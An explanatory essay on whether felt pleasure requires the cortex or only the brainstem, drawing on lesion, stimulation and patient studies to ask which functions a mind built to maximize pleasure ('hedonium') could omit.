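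In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) consider two brainstem structures the minimum for feeling. One is the ascending reticular activating system, a network of more than two dozen clusters of neurons that keeps the rest of the brain awake. The other is the periaqueductal gray, a cylinder of tissue around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, which they think makes experience pleasant or unpleasant. In several species of mammals, extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray on both sides removes almost every behavioral sign of consciousness. Smaller injuries can leave an animal awake but staring blankly, with no emotional expression.

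An animal with a blank stare may feel nothing, or it may be unable to express what it feels, since the periaqueductal gray also helps produce cries and other emotional behavior. Even if an animal needs this structure to feel, it may need others too. Most of the functions that Sal-Sarria and colleagues describe also involve pain, fear or defense, so the evidence for their theory is stronger for unpleasant feelings than for pleasure.

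Both structures lie within the brainstem, so the theory implies that even a decerebrate rat would have everything it needs to enjoy sugar, as long as the surgeon cuts above them. Someone who finds this implausible could still accept Merker's version, which requires more of the brain.

### Why might feeling require a cortex?

According to global workspace theory, specialized systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of these systems at once, through a network of neurons whose long fibers connect the frontal lobes with other parts of the cortex. For example, a woman absorbed in conversation might eat a good sauce without enjoying it. Once she notices the taste, she can savor it, describe it and ask for the recipe.

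A decorticate rat has no such network, so it would feel nothing. It would also feel nothing according to LeDoux and Brown's higher-order theory, which requires cortical circuits to represent the animal's own state. But a supporter of global workspace theory could define the workspace by its function rather than its location. According to Merker, the upper brainstem also gathers information from many sources and uses it to control the whole animal. If that is enough to make it a workspace, the decorticate rat might feel pleasure.

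Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less of the brain for conscious experience. When someone looks at a face, signals first sweep forward through the visual cortex. Lamme thinks this first sweep is unconscious, and that the person experiences the face when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if she isn't paying attention and couldn't report it. He developed the theory to explain vision, and the loops he describes are in the cortex, so on his version a decorticate rat would not feel pleasure. But neurons beneath the cortex also form loops, and the theory gives no clear reason why those couldn't produce a feeling.

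Other researchers think that experience depends on the back of the cortex. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, describe a man known as Patient A, who had lost most of both frontal lobes to surgery. He toured a neurological institute with a group that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. By contrast, damage toward the back of the cortex can remove faces or colors from a person's experience. This region also has less slow electrical activity when sleeping people are dreaming than when they are not. Because they are asleep in both cases, the difference isn't just between being awake and being asleep.

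If this view is right, a decorticate rat feels nothing, but a child with hydranencephaly might feel something, because the surviving cortex is usually at the back of the head. Ing and colleagues suggest that this tissue, together with a young brain's ability to reorganize, may be enough to make the children conscious. They cite a PET scan of a 16-year-old with hydranencephaly whose remaining occipital and frontal tissue was taking up glucose, which suggests it was working. The scan covers only one patient and doesn't show what the tissue was doing, but it is a reason to be more cautious about treating these children as if they had no cortex.

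Most of this evidence concerns perception. If damage to a woman's visual cortex stops her from seeing colors, she needs that cortex to see them, but she may not need any cortex to enjoy sugar. Merker can accept everything Boly and colleagues say about faces and colors, since he thinks the cortex supplies the contents of much of our experience.

The vegetative state is better evidence that all experience requires a cortex. Boly and colleagues say that patients with widespread damage to the cortex and its connections to the thalamus are unconscious, even when the brainstem is still active. They also report that 98% of patients who are still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury have damage to the back of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two hemispheres. If the brainstem were enough for feeling, we might expect more of these patients to show signs of feeling.

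Merker replies that an adult's brainstem has come to rely on the cortex. Another possible explanation is direct damage to deeper structures, which often occurs in injuries severe enough to destroy most of the cortex. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) points out that reported cases of total cortical destruction usually have causes such as poisoning or a failure of the brain's energy supply, which could also harm the structures beneath. Doctors also judge these patients from their behavior, which may not reveal everything they feel.

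### Does the brainstem produce experience or switch on the cortex?

In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that electrically stimulating the core of the brainstem in cats produced the kind of cortical activity seen in awake animals. Damage to the same region can cause a coma. Both sides therefore agree that people need their brainstem to be conscious, but disagree about whether the brainstem is enough, as Ing and colleagues explain.

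Boly and colleagues call the brainstem a background condition for experience, like the blood supply. Experience requires it, but it contributes nothing directly to what the experience is like. On this view, losing experience when the brainstem is damaged doesn't show that the brainstem produces experience. Solms thinks that the brainstem does produce feelings of its own.

Both views predict coma, so coma isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on whether a brain with a working brainstem and no cortex could feel. On Solms's view it could, while on the background view it couldn't, because the brainstem would have nothing left to switch on. The decorticate animals and the children have such brains, but they can't tell us whether they feel anything.

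An experiment on macaques has the same problem. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) describe how stimulating part of the thalamus woke anesthetized monkeys, and they fell unconscious again when it stopped. While awake, the monkeys responded to pain and to their surroundings but couldn't do tasks that required focused attention. Newen and Montemayor take this as evidence for a simple kind of consciousness that doesn't need the cortex. But the monkeys still had a cortex, and according to Coppola, experiments of this kind produced cortical activity like that of an awake animal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the thalamus can activate the cortex than that an animal can feel without a cortex.

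Coppola also compares what people report when doctors stimulate different parts of their brains. In a review of 1,537 cortical stimulations in 67 patients, stimulating the prefrontal cortex or the inner part of the back of the cortex rarely changed what patients experienced. Doctors stimulate deeper structures less often, but doing so has sometimes caused extreme pleasure or sudden depression. This suggests that deep structures strongly influence feeling. But they are connected to the cortex, so the current could have produced these feelings by changing activity there.

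### What happens to a cortex on its own?

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects much or all of one hemisphere but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. Afterward the child is still conscious, using the other hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere can't move the body or receive signals from it, so nobody can tell from the child's behavior whether that hemisphere still has experiences. Earlier brain scans had found organized activity in such hemispheres, and some researchers suggested that they might be "islands of awareness" that could, for example, dream.

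Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared EEGs from 10 awake children before and after such operations. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large area at the back and side in the other three. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, at fewer than two per second, while the EEG from the other side looked typical of wakefulness.

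Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply EEG power fell from low to high frequencies. A steeper fall usually means a person is less conscious. In the isolated cortex, the fall was as steep as in deep sleep, deep anesthesia or the vegetative state. Epilepsy had damaged this tissue before the operation, but that can't fully explain the result, because the change appeared only after surgeons had disconnected the tissue. The slow waves persisted for years in some patients.

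This is good evidence that the cortex can't stay awake for long without its normal connections, but weaker evidence that the isolated cortex feels nothing. Slow waves also occur in deep sleep, and people woken from it sometimes report dreams. Colombo and colleagues conclude only provisionally that awareness in the isolated cortex is reduced or absent. The operation cuts connections to the brainstem, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the other hemisphere, so we can't tell from this study which of them the cortex needs to stay awake.

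The study tested a cortex isolated from the brainstem, so it doesn't show whether a brainstem can feel without a cortex. If the isolated cortex had looked fully awake, that would have challenged the view that experience depends on the brainstem. Its activity was sleep-like, as people who hold that view would predict. Cortical theorists would predict the same result, because they accept that the brainstem has to switch the cortex on.

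### How careful reviewers weigh the evidence

Coppola concludes that only damage to the brain's oldest regions seems to abolish experience completely. After reviewing decorticate animals and people born without most of their cortex, he writes that the body, the environment and the structures beneath the cortex are sufficient for "behaviours that suggest basic experiences". He doesn't claim that they are sufficient for the experiences themselves. He also stresses that it matters how each person's brain developed.

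Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion in his 2017 *Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He investigated the view that consciousness requires a cortex because, if true, it would rule out consciousness in many animals at once. He did not find the case for it persuasive, but he also took seriously the evidence that people can do complicated things unconsciously. For example, after carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her visual cortex, a patient known as D.F. couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, yet she could turn a card to the correct angle and push it through. So a reader of his report could doubt both that feeling requires a cortex and that a decorticate rat's skillful behavior shows that it feels.

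As a compromise, Newen and Montemayor propose that pain, pleasure and other simple feelings can occur without a cortex, while focused attention and self-awareness need one. A rat without a cortex could then enjoy sugar in a limited way. However, they say these simple feelings evolved as an alarm for threats to the body, such as extreme heat or a lack of water. Pain and thirst fit that role easily, but it is much less clear why an alarm system would make sugar pleasant.

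In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether good and bad experiences require a cortex or whether the midbrain is enough. He therefore recommends taking precautions whenever there is a realistic possibility that a being can feel, without waiting for scientists to agree on a theory. For example, he argues that doctors making important decisions about the care of a patient in a vegetative state should not assume that the patient has no experiences. By the same reasoning, a doctor should give a child with hydranencephaly pain relief during surgery, and a parent has good reason to keep playing the music that makes the child smile.

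## What could be left out of a mind built to maximize pleasure?

Unlike doctors and parents, who make decisions about brains that already exist, someone designing a mind would have to decide which functions to include. If felt pleasure were all that mattered, any function not required for pleasure would waste energy. The evidence from patients suggests that a designer could probably leave out lasting memory or language. It doesn't show that a designer could leave out everything on Bostrom's list at once, and we know least about what people and animals feel when they have lost many of these functions.

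### Proposals for efficient pleasure

Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* begins by noting how little of the Sun's energy goes into animal nervous systems. Computers might one day simulate those nervous systems using much less energy, and designers could then streamline the software until it had "just the right features" for producing pleasure. Shulman doesn't say what those features are, but he allows that pleasure may involve conscious reflection and connections to decision-making and memory. His essay, which introduced hedonium, therefore leaves open whether hedonium would need some of the functions that Bostrom later left out.

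Shulman's main claim is that pleasure and pain should take about the same resources to produce. Humans may be able to feel pain more intensely than pleasure, but he thinks this is because an animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it can gain from one mating. A designer wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. One commenter objected that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be harder to produce. Another replied that evolution tied pain to bodily damage in animals, and that artificial minds need not work that way.

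Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, a question nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One possible unit of pleasure is the smallest difference a person can notice. But a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not strike us as especially happy. He also points out that the greatest total pleasure need not involve the most intense pleasure. It might come from a few ecstatic minds or from a huge number of mildly contented ones, and these could need very different designs.

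Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss digital minds that could turn resources into well-being more efficiently than any human. They point out that evolution limited human pleasure. People stop enjoying food when they are full, and boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures. A designer could leave out these limits. Shulman and Bostrom also think that large parts of the human brain contribute little to awareness. For example, much of the cortex processes detailed vision, but blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people.

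*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes some minds that would have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements than any human, so it is not proposing hedonium. It also counts rapid copying as a way to increase welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes this for confusing a mind that benefits more than a human with a group that benefits more because it is larger. That objection matters less for hedonium, since its supporters care about the total amount of pleasure.

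The most direct call to build it is the essay *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*. Illusionists about consciousness accept that people have experiences, but think we are mistaken in believing that these experiences have special properties, such as being impossible to describe or essentially private. On this view, pain doesn't accompany a physical process in the brain. It is that process, so anyone who built the right process for pleasure would have built pleasure. The essay's author thinks illusionism is about 60% likely to be true and proposes four steps:

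1. Collect the philosophical, psychological and neuroscientific evidence on pleasant and unpleasant experience.
2. Identify features that indicate when a system has such experiences.
3. Design simple mechanisms for pleasure and pain, and look for them in digital minds.
4. Build the pleasant ones, if that is cheap.

The author claims only that happiness that takes few resources to produce would be worth having, and doesn't want hedonium to replace everything else of value. The author doesn't say which functions hedonium would need, but suggests asking what a system represents, what it seeks and avoids, what it remembers and whether it models itself. The author rejects the further question of which of these generates consciousness, comparing it to asking which of a cell's activities generates life.

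One reader replied that explaining what pleasure does would soon require including goals, desires and a representation of value, so hedonium might need to think more than one would expect from its name. The reader also worried that if pleasure comes in degrees, the simplest system with any pleasure would have it only in the trivial way that a thermostat has a goal.

Another reader asked how to test whether the project had worked. The author answered that a complete neuroscience would explain what makes people report pleasure, and the builders could then check whether they had left anything out. This check would work well for a close copy of a human brain but less well for hedonium, which by design would lack many of the processes behind a human report. The builders would already need to know which of those processes were part of the pleasure and which only helped people talk about it.

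A designer could avoid much of this uncertainty by copying a mind that already feels pleasure. *hedonium is ai alignment* describes a universe full of devices that simulate "an enlightened monk at peak bliss". If a simulation can feel anything, a simulated monk is a good candidate. But simulating the whole monk would also use energy on his memory, language and plans. Each function the designers removed to save energy would make the copy less like the monk, which would weaken their reason to expect it to feel pleasure.

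### What happens when one function is lost

The table lists the best evidence for leaving out each of five functions. It concerns felt pleasure unless it mentions 'liking'.

| Function lost | Best evidence that pleasure survives | What the subjects still had | How strong is the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 'Wanting' | Rats with almost no dopamine in the striatum react normally to sugar. Apathetic people with Parkinson's disease rate milkshakes normally. | The rats had their cortex and pallidum. The people had some 'wanting', as well as language and memory. Both may have desired the taste while they had it. | Strong for 'liking' and fairly strong for felt pleasure. Weak for pleasure without any desire. |
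| Lasting memory | Amnesic patients stayed happy after forgetting most of a comedy, and tired of a food as they ate it. | Working memory, general knowledge, habits and language. | Strong for memory of events. No evidence for working memory. |
| Language | Many people with aphasia are not depressed. Jill Bolte Taylor recalled euphoria after losing most of her language. | Many concepts, much of their reasoning and often some language. | Moderate, because few studies measured enjoyment directly. |
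| Planning | Many people with large frontal injuries seem to keep most of their pleasures. | Language, habits, some ability to choose and the structures beneath the cortex. | Moderate at best, because some patients report duller feelings. |
| Self-model | People on psilocybin report bliss while their sense of self fades. | Probably a representation of how they felt, since they could report it later. | Fair for the life story and the body's boundaries. Very weak for representing one's current state. |

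In every row of the table, the subjects kept something related to the function they had lost. The evidence from amnesic patients would give a designer good reason to leave out a store of past events, but not the few seconds of memory that let the patients follow a joke.

Some arguments for leaving out the self-model confuse what people care about with what pleasure needs. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) observes that people rarely regret losing their sense of identity during an orgasm. This suggests that they don't mind losing it, but someone who briefly forgets her name and surroundings may still be representing how good she feels.

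### Why leaving out all five is different

Pleasure might survive the loss of language, planning, or lasting memory alone, but not the loss of all three together. Studying each loss separately wouldn't rule this out. If a table can stand on any three of its four legs, removing and replacing one leg at a time shows that no particular leg is necessary, but not that the table can stand without legs.

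If each of the five functions in the table is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. One has all five functions, five lack exactly one, and 26 lack two or more. So even perfect evidence about each single loss would leave those 26 untested, including the one with none of the five functions.

If global workspace theory is right that a taste becomes conscious by being available to many systems at once, pleasure could require some of these functions without requiring any particular one. When a woman loses her language, the taste of honey can still reach the systems she uses to remember and plan. If she loses her memory instead, she can still describe the taste. But if a designer removed all the systems that could use the taste, there might be nothing left for it to be available to.

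Pleasure might instead work like a radio, which can still play music with its clock, alarm and display all removed, because the music never depended on any of them. To tell whether pleasure is more like the table or the radio, we need cases in which several functions are missing together.

In a few cases, pleasure seems to occur without several of these functions at once. The Iowa patients who enjoyed comedies may have lost some of their ability to picture the future as well as their memory for events. The starving rats had no language and very little 'wanting'. A newborn has no language or life story and presumably makes no plans, yet reacts to sugar much as adults do. Newborns are probably the best evidence, because most people are confident that babies have feelings. But babies do want milk, their brains include a cortex, and they can't tell us what they feel.

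Decorticate rats and children with hydranencephaly come closer to losing every function on the list, because so many of those functions depend on the cortex. But even they haven't lost all of them, since the rats seek out play and learn to escape from water, and many of the children recognize familiar voices. These cases also provide the weakest evidence of feeling.

We should expect evidence of pleasure to get weaker as a mind loses functions. Someone who tells us a film made her happy needs language, enough memory to understand our question and some representation of how she feels. An animal that works for a reward needs to want it. A mind without any of these functions couldn't tell us about its pleasure or work to get more, and it wouldn't remember the pleasure later. If it felt intense bliss, we would have very little basis for knowing this besides a theory of how pleasure works.

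### How many neurons would be left?

Judging by neuron counts alone, a mind built for pleasure might be tiny. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues published counts from the brains of adult men. They broke the tissue down into a liquid, stained the cell nuclei to show which came from neurons, and counted them in samples. According to BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, they found an average of 86 billion neurons, of which 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain* puts about 16 billion neurons (19%) in the cerebral cortex and only about 0.7 billion (0.8%) in the rest of the brain.

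If a designer removed the cerebellum from a human brain, about 17 billion neurons would remain, a fifth of the original number. Removing the cortex as well would leave about 0.7 billion, less than 1% of the original. These include the neurons of the basal ganglia, hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain four of the six hotspots in the rat map. So if a decorticate person can feel pleasure, more than 99% of a human brain's neurons may be unnecessary for it.

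The counts are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), a commentary in the journal *Brain*, argues that nobody can properly justify the current estimates. But the total would have to be badly wrong to overturn the finding that the cerebellum has most of the neurons and the regions outside the cerebellum and cortex have very few.

The first step, removing the cerebellum, has some support from people born without one. *Small but Mighty* reports that every well-studied case involved problems with movement, such as late walking or slurred speech, and problems with thinking or learning. It calls the claim in some popular accounts that these people are completely normal a myth. Still, some of them learned to walk and talk, so a person can apparently be conscious without most of the usual neurons.

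People born without a cerebellum provide little evidence about pleasure. According to *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, many people with the condition die young, and the few reports on how survivors behave are inconsistent and mostly concern movement and thinking. Many survivors could presumably describe their pleasures, so researchers could ask them to rate foods or music. This makes the first step, leaving out the cerebellum, far easier to test than leaving out the cortex.

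Small pieces of the cerebellum usually remain, too, and a remnant too small to look important on a scan could contain a lot of neurons. In a normal cerebellum, 1% of the tissue has about 0.7 billion neurons, as many as the whole brain has outside the cerebellum and cortex. The remnants may be less densely packed than normal tissue, so this isn't an estimate of how many neurons the patients have.

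The second step, removing the cortex, is much harder to justify, because most of the evidence for it comes from decorticate rats and children with hydranencephaly.

### Why neuron counts don't measure pleasure

Even if both steps worked, it wouldn't follow that pleasure takes less than 1% of the brain's computing, because neurons differ greatly in how much they do. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells, which typically receive only about four main inputs. A Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can receive more than 100,000, but a neuron count weights the two equally. According to BioNumbers, the regions outside the cerebellum and cortex make up 7.8% of the brain's mass, about ten times their share of its neurons. Neither percentage measures how many calculations those regions perform or how much energy a computer would need to imitate them.

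Some of the remaining 0.7 billion neurons, such as those that control breathing, would also be useless to a mind in a computer. But a computer might need a lot of hardware to imitate a single complicated neuron. So the human neuron count doesn't set a minimum or a maximum for the size of an efficient mind.

Neuron counts also don't measure how intense a pleasure is. If they did, a person without a cerebellum would have about a fifth of the usual pleasure, and nothing about these patients suggests that. Which neurons a brain loses seems to matter more than how many. A small injury at the back of a rat's pallidum makes it gape at sugar, but silencing the orbitofrontal hotspot makes no detectable difference. Shulman suggested comparing pleasure and pain partly by the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved, but Knutsson points out that we would have to identify equal amounts of pleasure and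 pain before counting the neurons behind each.

### What might have to stay

Even in the simplest mind, felt pleasure may require something to be pleased by, an evaluation of it as good, and whatever makes that evaluation felt.

The hotspot experiments support the first requirement, because stimulation amplified rats' reactions to a taste but didn't produce them when there was no taste. This might mean a mind needs sensations, which Bostrom's hedonium lacks. But it may not need working senses. Ecstatic seizures can cause bliss when nothing pleasant is happening outside the brain, and a designer could perhaps replace a tongue with a constant internal signal for sweetness. It is harder to say whether pleasure could exist without any object. The amnesic patients' happiness outlasted most of their memory of the film, but they were still aware of the room, their bodies and the researchers' questions.

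The second requirement arises because what a sensation represents isn't enough to make it pleasant. The rats that were short of sodium showed that the brain must also relate a taste to the body's needs. A designer might hope to keep only the final evaluation and fix it permanently at "wonderful". Shulman seems to mean something like this when he writes that in hedonium, pleasure "is set to maximum" and no longer helps to control behavior.

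A verdict that can't change may not count as an evaluation. If the needle of a fuel gauge is glued at "full", the gauge no longer measures fuel. Critics of hedonium have argued online that a program that only repeats "I am happy" isn't happy. If the English words "happy" and "miserable" swapped meanings, the program's output would mean that it was miserable, although nothing inside the program had changed. On this view, a state is an evaluation only because of how it is connected to other things, such as its causes and the behavior it produces.

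This objection is convincing against a program that only prints words, but less so against a brain that has stopped changing. If someone's pallidum were stuck in the state it is in when he tastes honey, he might feel constant pleasure because of what that state is like, not because it gives him information. To be safe, a designer could build a mind that never encounters a bitter taste but would evaluate one as bad. That mind would need more resources than one whose evaluation could not change, because it would have circuits it never used.

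The third requirement is the most uncertain, because theories of consciousness differ on what makes a state felt. It might take a workspace, a thin self-model or an upper brainstem that chooses between actions, or it might take very little. Shulman and Bostrom cite work by Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) suggesting that many theories of consciousness, once stated precisely enough to program, seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. Supporters of hedonium could take this as good news, but it could also mean that the theories are missing something. Illusionists would deny that the third requirement is separate. In their view, a system that represents and responds to the good taste in all the relevant ways needs nothing more, though someone still has to work out which ways are relevant.

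A function could also affect how much a pleasure is worth without being needed for it. Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, suggests that a creature's awareness that it is the one suffering may change the character of its pain, and perhaps how bad the pain is for it, without making the pain more intense. Something similar could be true of pleasure. Dung also takes seriously the idea that experiences with no positive or negative valence can contribute to well-being. If they can, a mind stripped of perception and thought might have less well-being than it could, even with as much pleasure as possible.

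The same is true if welfare consists in getting what one wants. EA Forum's *Hedonium* explains that people sometimes use "utilitronium" to mean hedonium, but that it can also mean whatever a utilitarian considers valuable, including satisfied preferences. Matter arranged to satisfy preferences would need to have preferences, so its designer couldn't leave out desire.

### Would the smallest mind be the most efficient?

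A designer who knew exactly what pleasure required might still want to include more, because maximizing total pleasure depends on how much pleasure each mind produces for the resources it uses. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, it is best to build many tiny minds, and if welfare grows faster, it is best to build a few giant ones.

Suppose a designer has *B* units of resources and uses *c* units to build each mind, which then has *W*(*c*) units of pleasure. The designer can build *B*/*c* minds, so the total pleasure is *B* × *W*(*c*)/*c*. If *W*(*c*) is the square root of *c*, 4 units of resources can produce one large mind with 2 units of pleasure or four small minds with a total of 4. If *W*(*c*) is *c* squared, the large mind has 16 units of pleasure and the four small minds still have a total of 4.

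Now suppose that a mind needs more than some minimum amount of resources, *m*, to feel anything, and that a mind using an amount *c* feels pleasure equal to the square root of *c* − *m*. Building as many minds as possible with only *m* each would produce no pleasure. Total pleasure from a fixed supply of resources is greatest when *c* = 2*m*. Half of each mind's resources would then go to things that pleasure could exist without but that make it more intense.

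Nobody knows the real formula, but the example shows why a function can be unnecessary for pleasure and still worth including. The orbitofrontal hotspot may be one such case, since it can increase 'liking' but doesn't seem to be necessary for it. Whether a designer should keep such a region would depend on whether something else could drive the circuits beneath it using fewer resources.

### Could a copy skip growing up?

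A mind might need some functions, perhaps including language, only while its capacity for pleasure is developing. But a designer wouldn't have to raise every mind from infancy. Shulman and Bostrom note that a copy of a mature digital mind can immediately replace a deleted one, whereas people take nine months to produce a baby.

Copying would greatly reduce the computing needed to develop each mind. If raising the original took as much computing as running a finished mind for 20 years, and the designer then made a million copies, each copy's share would equal about ten minutes of running time.

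Some philosophers think that whether a mind has experiences depends on its history as well as its present structure. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske argued that a state represents something only if it has acquired the function of doing so, for example through evolution. An exact duplicate of a person that formed by chance when lightning struck a swamp would therefore have no experiences. This is hard to believe, because the duplicate would act as if it enjoyed jokes and food. The argument is also weaker against a deliberate copy, because the copy's states come from a mind that did evolve and learn.

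Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. So if a copy feels the same pleasure as a mind that grew up, its pleasure matters just as much. But the principle applies only if their experiences are the same, and it can't be used to determine whether they are.

The larger problem is that a copy of an adult brain would skip development but still need its results. Suppose learning to speak changes a child's pleasure circuits. A designer could then copy the adult brain and delete its language areas without damaging pleasure only if the pleasure circuits no longer used those areas. Some adults who lose language still seem to enjoy things, which suggests that pleasure doesn't depend on language in this way.

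The evidence is less encouraging for leaving out the cortex. If Merker is right that an adult's brainstem has come to rely on the cortex, a designer who copied an ordinary adult's brain and deleted the cortex would reproduce the kind of injury that usually leaves adults in a vegetative state. The designer could instead copy a brain that developed without a cortex, but that copy would feel pleasure only if the original did.
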